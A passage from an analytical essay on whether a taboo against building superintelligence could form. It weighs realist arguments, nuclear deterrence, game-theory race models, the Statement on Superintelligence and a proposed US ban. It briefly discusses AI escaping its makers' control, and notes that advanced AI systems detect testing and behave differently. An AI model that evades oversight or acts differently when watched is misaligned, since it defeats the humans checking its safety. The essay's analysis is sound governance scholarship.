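Weaker AI could supply much of this wealth, however. British slave traders had no comparable fallback in 1807. A ban on superintelligence would cost a country only the difference between what superintelligence would earn and what the best permitted AI could. But nobody knows how large that difference is, and companies that want to build superintelligence have an incentive to call it enormous.

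### Who believes in the prize

Realists expect governments to act on what they think a technology is worth, so their argument depends on whether leaders believe such forecasts. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. It wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI equipment in the system that ranks defence orders. All twelve members approved the report.

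Commission member Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover on AGI. In its next annual report, the commission claimed that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

In September 2026 President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race will gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). He also vowed at the United Nations that the United States would lead in "super intelligence" and rejected global control of it, according to Ward Clark (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin 2026) describes similar worries from Brian Mast, who chairs the House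 Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks.

These politicians have not endorsed every step of Aschenbrenner's argument. A president who says the AI race will decide who leads the world may be thinking of exports and drones. But the realist argument needs only that leaders expect AI to give a large advantage and fear that a rival will get it first.

Some of the people who promote the race could also profit from it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. OpenAI had called for more government funding for AI a week earlier, according to ThePrint's copy of the Reuters story. Gas officers and chemical companies had similar motives when they exaggerated the power of gas in the 1920s.

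It is less clear that Chinese leaders are running the same race. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful tool. If Chan is right, Beijing would give up less under a taboo on superintelligence than Washington assumes, because China's leaders are not trying to build it. But a government can change its aims, and Americans who hear that China isn't racing may see a chance to get further ahead.

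### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, rejects the claim that AI could disarm a nuclear power. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he uses "AGI" for everything from current AI to superintelligence, so his argument covers both. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker even if it cared less about the outcome. Nuclear weapons made major war more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it. A country that grew immensely rich through AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

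To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with superintelligence would need to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or block nearly all of them in flight. Fearon argues that a first strike on this scale would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Suppose an attacker had to hit 200 targets and had an independent 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them would be 0.999^200, or about 82 percent, which leaves a nearly one in five chance that at least one would survive.

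The defender could also make the task harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and disconnecting its control systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Russia or the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. A commander could choose among plans by tossing a coin in private, and no machine, however intelligent, could predict the result without detailed information about the toss.

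Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. New missiles can change course in flight, and a state that doubted its missiles would get through could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon doubts that AI could detect every such attempt.

He compares such debates to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people can assume AI will have any power that physics allows, no defence against it is possible. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such power would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. On this reasoning, the most extreme claims about superintelligence are better arguments for forbidding it than for building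 it first. A realist would reply that a government may still choose to race because it distrusts its enemy far more than itself.

Aschenbrenner and Fearon also disagree about how quickly a leader could field new weapons. Aschenbrenner pictures a leader who invents and builds them before its rivals can adapt. Fearon stresses that turning an idea into a working weapon takes factories, supply chains and training. He admits that delays matter for the defender too, at least in conventional war. But the attacker would need untried weapons to work almost perfectly, while the defender could do a lot with decoys, hidden bombs and better-protected communications. Fearon's argument is stronger when the target is a large nuclear power that had some warning.

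Fearon's argument doesn't cover most countries, because only nine have nuclear weapons. He expects AI to make armies better at seizing territory from countries without them, and perhaps at taking disputed land of minor importance from nuclear powers. An AI that manipulated a country's leaders or population would also defeat the defences he describes. He regards that as fanciful but says he would have no answer to it.

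If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not bring a decisive strategic advantage over a well-armed nuclear state. It would still bring great wealth and stronger conventional forces, so the weak version of the realist claim would predict a difficult campaign for a taboo. But superintelligence would belong in the same category as other valuable technologies.

Leaders may not find Fearon convincing, however. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government might race or attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Even if Fearon persuades scholars, then, superintelligence might be no easier to stigmatize.

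### Slow adoption and stolen models

A decisive lead has to last long enough for its owner to use it. Mueller expects armies and large economies to need more than a few years to integrate AGI. If so, the first country to build it would gain its advantages gradually, and others would have time to copy them. He suggests that China might let the Americans win the race, spy on the results and then try to put them to better use.

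China may also have an advantage in using AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that Chinese factories produce valuable data as they adopt AI and can use that data to improve their systems. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, need less computing power to run well. American limits on the chips China can buy for training may therefore not stop it from building an advantage in manufacturing.

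The gap between the United States and China at the AI frontier is already small. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in April 2026 that China's most advanced AI was generally thought to be about seven months behind America's. Two months later, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified at another hearing, where witnesses warned that China's economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier, 2026). In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its companies extracted from American models, and that Chinese open models were performing close to the frontier.

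Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American companies protected their secrets so poorly that China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution than the Americans. He could accept the estimated seven-month lead and still call it decisive, because he expects AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months. Someone who expects slow adoption would consider seven months almost no lead.

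Theft and copying reduce the advantage superintelligence offers, since a lead that rivals can steal is unlikely to bring lasting dominance. They also make a taboo harder to enforce, because a government that renounced superintelligence would have to worry about thieves as well as rival laboratories. Progress may also be too gradual to provoke a taboo. If each improvement in AI earns money, companies may pass any threshold for superintelligence without a single moment at which the public objects.

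In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should worry less about winning the AI race. They propose strengthening its AI industry against disruption and developing counters to rivals' AI weapons, so that the country could avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. Their strategy does not restrict AI progress, but it matters for a taboo because a state gives up less by not trying to be first if it is better able to survive being second.

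### Regulating a weapon before its first use

Unlike the Baruch plan, a ban on superintelligence would not require any government to give up an arsenal, and no company would have to close a working business. Opponents of superintelligence can also argue that its makers might lose control of it, a danger that gas and lasers never posed to their owners to the same degree.

States have occasionally regulated weapons at this stage. In 1868 Russia invited other governments to St Petersburg to discuss explosive bullets. Engineers had designed the bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 some would also explode inside a human body. Nineteen states agreed not to use them against one another. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, insisted that the promise bind only the signatories, which left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonial wars.

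Britain's changing view of air power shows that a weapon's expected value can also win support for a ban. In 1899 the Hague conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Britain refused to ratify the rule, and Lord Wolseley, who commanded its army, wanted the armed forces to explore such bombing because better weapons could compensate for smaller numbers. By 1907 the British had begun to fear that aircraft would threaten their naval supremacy, and they supported extending the ban. France, Germany and Italy opposed the extension. The legal scholar Arthur Kuhn wrote in 1910 that their opposition reflected the progress each had made in aeronautics.

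In 1907 Britain wanted to ban bombing from the air because it thought the weapon would be powerful and would help its rivals more. This is consistent with realism, since Britain was protecting its relative power, but it means that a technology's high expected value does not always work against a ban. Today's strongest countries, above all the United States, have the most to lose from a technology that would make their present forces obsolete. The analogy is imperfect because the United States also leads in AI, whereas Britain was behind in the air. American leaders may become more interested in a ban if they begin to doubt that they will win the AI race.

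The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 110 parties by July 2024, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*. Campaigners for the ban had no victims to show. But early in 1995 two kinds of laser weapon that could be used against people were on sale, and officials who had dismissed the danger as remote began to pay attention. The campaigners also drew on the stigma against gas, much as delegates in 1899 had condemned expanding bullets because they resembled explosive bullets, which were already banned.

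Opponents of superintelligence could compare it to nuclear weapons in the same way, but unlike the comparison with gas, this one reminds governments of the enormous power that the first nuclear state acquired. The commission that wanted the United States to race to AGI chose the Manhattan Project as its model.

The small number of countries and companies near the frontier makes a ban easier to negotiate and enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have controlled for decades to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training centres to need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. But he also expects algorithms to account for at least half of AI progress, and governments cannot track ideas the way they track chips. As models become cheaper to run and easier to copy, more actors could also come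 within reach of superintelligence, which would make a ban harder to maintain.

Early rules can also prove useful after they fail. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing civilians, which no major power adopted. Governments soon bombed cities on a vast scale. But the League of Nations cited the rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it judged the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States finally agreed on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on land in 1977, 78 years after the ban on bombing from balloons. If Fearon is right about deterrence and AI spreads slowly, opponents of superintelligence could likewise hope to win rules after early ones fail. If the first builder gained a decisive strategic advantage, the other states would be unable to demand new rules.

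## Does the risk of losing control weaken the realist argument?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence will be able to direct it. If its makers lose control of it, the AI will pursue its own ends and no country will gain the advantage, including the one that built it. A government that thinks this is likely has a selfish reason to hold back.

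This reply challenges only the value of superintelligence to states, not realism itself. If governments came to see superintelligence as a weapon that would probably turn on its owner, they would see little military value in it, and even the strong version of the realist claim would allow a stigma against it. But governments might also hold back out of fear alone, without any stigma.

### The Manhattan Trap

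Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that the risk is much higher if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it does not.

Losing control would do more damage because an AI that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. It would also be more likely. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals who saw slow progress could catch up or attack the project. A sudden leap leaves little time to test whether the methods that controlled a weaker system still work on a far stronger one. Racing makes this worse by drawing researchers away from work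 on control.

If this is right, the risk of losing control of AI grows with the strategic advantage it offers, so the risk weakens the realist argument most where that argument looks strongest. People who expect AI to spread slowly have less reason to fear losing control, but also less reason to race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which lists three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. Realists say that no authority exists above states. A state with a decisive advantage could become that authority, but so could an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

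Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China does not attack while it is falling behind and the American government cares whether the AI pursues the goals its makers intend. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other will and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees at least one chance in nine that its rival will do the same, so inspectors would not need to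 catch every violation. But Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need even odds that its rival was holding back.

They also describe a case in which they would expect a race. In this case, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that, if it stops, China will build it instead, which would leave Americans either dead or at China's mercy. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, because that carries the lower risk.

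The result depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. If the government thought extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, and expected China to keep control of its own AI, it would stop. The physicist Arthur Compton gave extinction far more weight. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. Others took the opposite view during the Cold War, saying "better dead than Red." Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials who reason this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

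### Kahn's doomsday machine

Strategists have previously imagined a weapon too dangerous for its owner. In 1960 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a Doomsday Machine, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would bury a device capable of killing everyone on earth, connected to a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over American territory. Barring coding errors, it looked like an ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

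According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped to found, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine failed on control, because if deterrence broke down it would kill too many people without giving anyone a chance to intervene. Kahn thought it would be unacceptable even if leaders held the trigger themselves. He did not believe the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few people the power of life and death over the whole world.

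Kahn had worried that some colonel would draw up an official requirement for a Doomsday Machine, and he was surprised that people unanimously rejected the idea. He judged that most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than build one. He put this down partly to morality and to practical men's repugnance for a device aimed at their own people. But he thought the main reason was that both superpowers were fairly satisfied with the world as it was. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union expected to gain more without running excessive risks.

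This is some evidence that a government can refuse a powerful weapon because it would endanger its owner, but it is a limited precedent for superintelligence. The machine's only function was to kill everyone, so it offered neither wealth nor victory, and nobody thought better engineering would make it safe. The companies that want to build superintelligence expect to control it and profit from it.

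The aversion did not extend to every risk of annihilation. Kahn also described a Homicide Pact, in which two enemies each ensure that they will destroy the other if deterrence fails. He noticed that policymakers minded this less, because they preferred being killed by the other side to being killed by their own equipment. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They suggest that such automation might appeal most to weaker states losing ground.

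### When does a pause pay?

The argument so far depends on how bad losing control would be compared with losing the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to put numbers on this. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built. A state that pauses avoids this danger and moves more slowly. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers and admit that such estimates are very uncertain. A state will join a mutual pause if

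C ≥ W/(1−s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1, where B = (1−s)/σ.

The symbols mean the following:

- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. Both states pay it, whichever of them caused the disaster.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1−W, so W = 1 means that the loser gets nothing.
- s is the chance that a racing state keeps control if it wins, here 0.85, so 1−s is the 15 percent risk.
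- σ (sigma) is uncertainty about the technology. When it is close to zero, even a slight lead guarantees victory. When it is larger, luck matters more.
- B is the boost in speed that a state gets from racing while its rival pauses.
- P_lose is the chance that the state would lose if both states made the same choice. At parity it is 0.5.

For two evenly matched states with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, B is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and 1 − e^(−1.5) is about 0.78. Then (1/0.15) × 0.78 × 0.5 is about 2.6, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.6. Each state will therefore keep to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

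If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one cheats, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but winning then carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. If losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), cheating is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so the state does better by cheating. If losing control is 1.6 times as bad (C = 1.6), cheating is worth 0.50, the same as keeping the agreement.

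A threshold of 1.6 is low for anyone who takes extinction seriously. When W = 1, winning the race is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so a catastrophe at the threshold is worse than losing by 1.6 times the gap between losing and winning. Most people would probably place human extinction much further below a Chinese or American victory than that.

Pausing alone is much harder. A state that pauses while its rival races cuts its own chance of winning to 18 percent, and it still suffers if the rival loses control. It will do this only if C reaches about 8.9. The formula gives these thresholds for other cases:

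| Situation | C needed to join a mutual pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage falls to W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty rises to σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with 80 percent odds | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Laggard with 20 percent odds | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Roussel and colleagues use such thresholds to sort the possibilities into four "worlds". At parity, both states race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption), and each state pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). Trust lies in between, where neither state has a reason to switch if both are pausing or both are racing. The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses, and the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

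A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier, as the weak version of the realist claim predicts. C + 1 is proportional to W, so the less the winner gains, the less severe a catastrophe has to be to make a pause worthwhile. If James Fearon is right that nuclear powers could still deter a rival with superintelligence, W is lower than Aschenbrenner thinks, and the two states could accept a pause without believing that a catastrophe would be very severe.

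However, the model treats W and C as independent, while Katzke and Futerman argue that a more decisive weapon is also more dangerous to lose control of. On their account, raising W also raises C and the 15 percent risk. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so it is unclear from the model whether a bigger prize makes a pause harder overall.

### A pause still delivers the prize

In the formula, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them eventually builds superintelligence even if both pause. By pausing, each state gives up only the chance to get ahead of its rival. Campaigners for a taboo, however, want nobody to build superintelligence, at least for a long time.

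*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, models that choice more directly. If nobody builds superintelligence, neither side gains or loses. A state that builds alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, states can keep to an agreement not to build if they think a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. With a 15 percent risk, the same formula gives a threshold of 5.7 times.

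The post's threshold of 5.7 is not directly comparable with Roussel and colleagues' 1.6, because the post measures gains and losses from the present world and they measure from losing the race. The post puts the present world halfway between winning and losing, so its threshold is about 2.3 on their scale. A lasting ban therefore requires more of a state than a pause does, but not vastly more.

The threshold depends heavily on how a government rates a world without superintelligence. If it considers that world no better than losing the race, C must reach 5.7, but if it considers it 80 percent as good as winning, C need only reach 0.3. Kahn made the same point about the Doomsday Machine when he called both superpowers status quo powers. A taboo would therefore appeal most to governments that like their present position, and less to those that expect decline or hope superintelligence will cure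 diseases and make their people rich.

### Perceived risk and the temptation of the laggard

Governments act on the risk they perceive. Suppose a government thinks the chance of losing control is 1 percent instead of 15, and that racing still brings the same gain in speed. At parity, with W = 1, C would have to reach about 38 before that government would keep to a mutual pause. A government that believes extinction is incomparably worse than defeat would still agree to the pause, but the argument would depend on that belief.

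Roussel and colleagues accept that perceptions matter, and cite polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes as evidence that concern is rising. Much of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration announced that it was pursuing "global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. This disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of an AI that escaped control.

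The two states may also disagree about the risk or be in different positions. In the table, a leader with 80 percent odds would join a mutual pause at almost any value of C, the harm from a catastrophe, but its rival with 20 percent odds would refuse until C reached 3.1. If C is 2, the laggard races, so the leader races too because that is better for it than pausing alone. With a larger gap, the leader may stop anyway. If its odds are 90 percent, it will pause alone once C reaches about 1, while the laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7.

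*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's recklessness could spread to the other. The players were volunteers in a simplified game, not governments risking their countries' survival. Still, the result fits the model, so the country with the least to lose by gambling may decide whether a taboo holds.

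### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a simpler model of a race to AGI. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

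The gain from accelerating against a careful rival is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, and a careful pace is stable as long as each expects the other to keep to it.

The RAND model produces much the same result as Roussel and colleagues' model with the same assumptions. Racing against a paused rival cut the rival's odds to 18 percent, so x is 0.18 and c must exceed 0.32 times the gap between A and B. If acceleration creates a 15 percent chance of disaster, the disaster must be a little more than twice as bad as the first mover's advantage is good.

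But in the RAND model, no danger is great enough to make a country slow down alone. Once one country accelerates, both face the full danger, c, so the other can only improve its position by accelerating too. A race therefore remains a stable outcome even when the danger outweighs the prize. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would need a shared understanding of the risks and ways to check on each other.

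They also let the race run over many rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. A careful pace is easier to sustain when it pays well in the meantime and AGI seems unlikely in any given round. If so, cooperation would become harder as governments came to believe AGI was near. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

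Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is certain to arrive and that both countries see the same benefits and risks. Cooperation in their model means developing AGI more carefully, so we can learn little from the model about a taboo on building AGI. It does show where a stigma could help, because in a coordination game each government needs confidence that the other will hold back. If officials and scientists in both countries thought that building superintelligence was disgraceful, each government would have some reason to expect restraint from the other, even if the stigma did not change what either stood to gain. Fear of the AI alone cannot give a government that confidence, since a frightened government may still believe that its rival is reckless.

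Katzke and Futerman doubt that any commitment could outweigh a state's concern for its survival, so they rely on verification. They share Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about a treaty on AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would be easier to control. It would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no country's economy would depend on it yet. They concede that cheaper or more dispersed training would make control harder.

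### If control gets easier

A stigma based on danger can weaken as safety improves. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, cutting the risk of losing control from 15 percent to 5 percent raises the cost, C, needed for a mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.9. This probably understates the effect, because their model assumes that a safer race is also slower. If better methods let a state race just as fast with a 5 percent risk, C would have to reach 6.8. Each advance in control makes building superintelligence more attractive to a government that had held back only out of fear.

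Companies may also offset part of the improvement by going faster. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), more productive safety work lowers the risk of disaster, but racing labs respond by speeding up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. When safety work becomes 25 percent more productive, for instance, labs raise the share of their computing used for research from 50 to 61 percent.

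Rendall and colleagues want states to share methods for keeping AI under control, because no country benefits if its rival's AI escapes. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these methods creates an awkward choice for people who want both safer AI and a taboo, because it would reduce the danger if someone builds superintelligence but also remove a reason not to build it.

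The stigma could fade while the danger remained. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AGI could make governments complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led people to assume that deterrence will always work. Advanced AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good test results may not show that the control problem is solved.

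Some opponents of superintelligence accept that a ban should end when the danger does. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide halt to frontier AI that would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could resume without catastrophe. They think this could take decades. Governments would have to commit to less than under a permanent ban, but there would be constant argument over whether the condition had been met. People who hold a taboo, by contrast, mostly don't ask whether the forbidden act has become safe.

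A taboo can still begin with a danger. By 1965, twenty years on, the nuclear taboo covered even hypothetical weapons like Samuel Cohen's, which would have done no more harm than ordinary bombs. A stigma against superintelligence that began with the risk of losing control would have to stop depending on that risk before anyone solved the control problem, or seemed to.

Opponents could also raise an objection that better control would not answer. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would give a few people a decisive advantage over their own country. That would make a coup easier, and a secret, hurried project would leave the public no say in how those people used their power. Kahn raised the same objection to a human-operated Doomsday Machine. Voters and legislators have reason to share this worry, but the leaders who would control the AI have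 much less, and in a dictatorship they may see such power as an advantage.

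## What has happened so far to attempts to stigmatize superintelligence?

On 22 October 2025, more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for an end to work on superintelligence. The campaigns against poison gas and nuclear weapons took decades, so after fourteen months it is too early to tell whether a taboo on superintelligence will form. But enough time has passed to compare early events with what realists and constructivists would each have expected.

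Realists would expect condemnation from people and countries with no prospect of building superintelligence, since they give up nothing by condemning it. They would expect governments and companies near the frontier to keep building, whatever they say, for fear that a rival won't stop. Constructivists would expect that as more people came to think it wrong to build superintelligence, leaders would start to excuse or justify building it well before they stopped.

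Politicians explain most of their decisions to voters, so an excuse is good evidence of a stigma only if it acknowledges the rule against the act, as Iraq's excuse for gassing Iranians did.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, organized the Statement on Superintelligence. Silicon Valley ignored the group's March 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The new statement goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably," and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute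 listed 134,015.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the best-known signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. It also names Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the people it names runs a leading AI company or had a superintelligence project to give up, as realists would expect.

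The Statement asks for a prohibition but does not stigmatize the people who build superintelligence as wrongdoers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore came much closer to stigma when he called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral."

Scientists could meet the Statement's first condition by solving the control problem, but that would not meet the second, because even an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would need the public's consent.

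Moore also called superintelligence "completely unnecessary," as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Several signatories argued that controllable AI tools could cure diseases and raise productivity without it. If the realists are right, this argument about superintelligence's value is the one campaigners most need to win. It is stronger for economic benefits than for military ones, since these tools offer no military dominance.

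Critics replied that the signatories did not know how to carry out a prohibition safely, and that a prohibition might set off uncontrollable social changes. In *AI 140 trying to hold the line*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that these critics were willing to build superintelligence without knowing how to do that safely. He gave more credit to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, for asking some of the right questions about the proposal. Krishnan was at least treating the idea as worth arguing about.

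### What the polls measure

The institute published a national US poll alongside the Statement. According to the institute's summary, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The poll doesn't support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." Someone can reject unregulated development and still want the United States to win a regulated race, and the other 95 percent presumably include people with no opinion.

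Later polls by organizations without a stake in the campaign also found unease about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll from that September found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opponents of the atomic bomb started with much less public support, since most Americans approved of its use against Japan.

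None of these polls asked whether a person who builds superintelligence is doing something shameful. People can think a technology is moving too fast without despising anyone who uses it. Much of the anger over AI is also about its environmental and local effects rather than superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Towns across the country are trying to block data centres because of concerns about water, farmland and electricity bills. If they succeed, they could slow the race to superintelligence without stigmatizing it.

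### A bill to make it a crime

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would put the prohibition into American law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no person or company could develop or deploy superintelligence, and work on the most advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty." The sponsors compare these sentences to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This borrows an older stigma, as the campaign against blinding lasers borrowed the stigma against gas. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

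The bill has to define superintelligence, whereas the Statement's supporters could leave that to experts. It covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much looser than the usual definition of superintelligence, because an AI that only matched people could meet it. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A stigma on superintelligence would be hard to sustain if people thought it applied to the chatbots they already use.

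Employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the present course would most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Realists would not have expected people whose careers depend on frontier AI to ask Congress to outlaw what their employers might build, but these employees do not decide what their companies build.

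The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the sponsors as leading progressives, but Sanders had shared a platform with Bannon at a conference on AI a week earlier, so the cause is not confined to one party.

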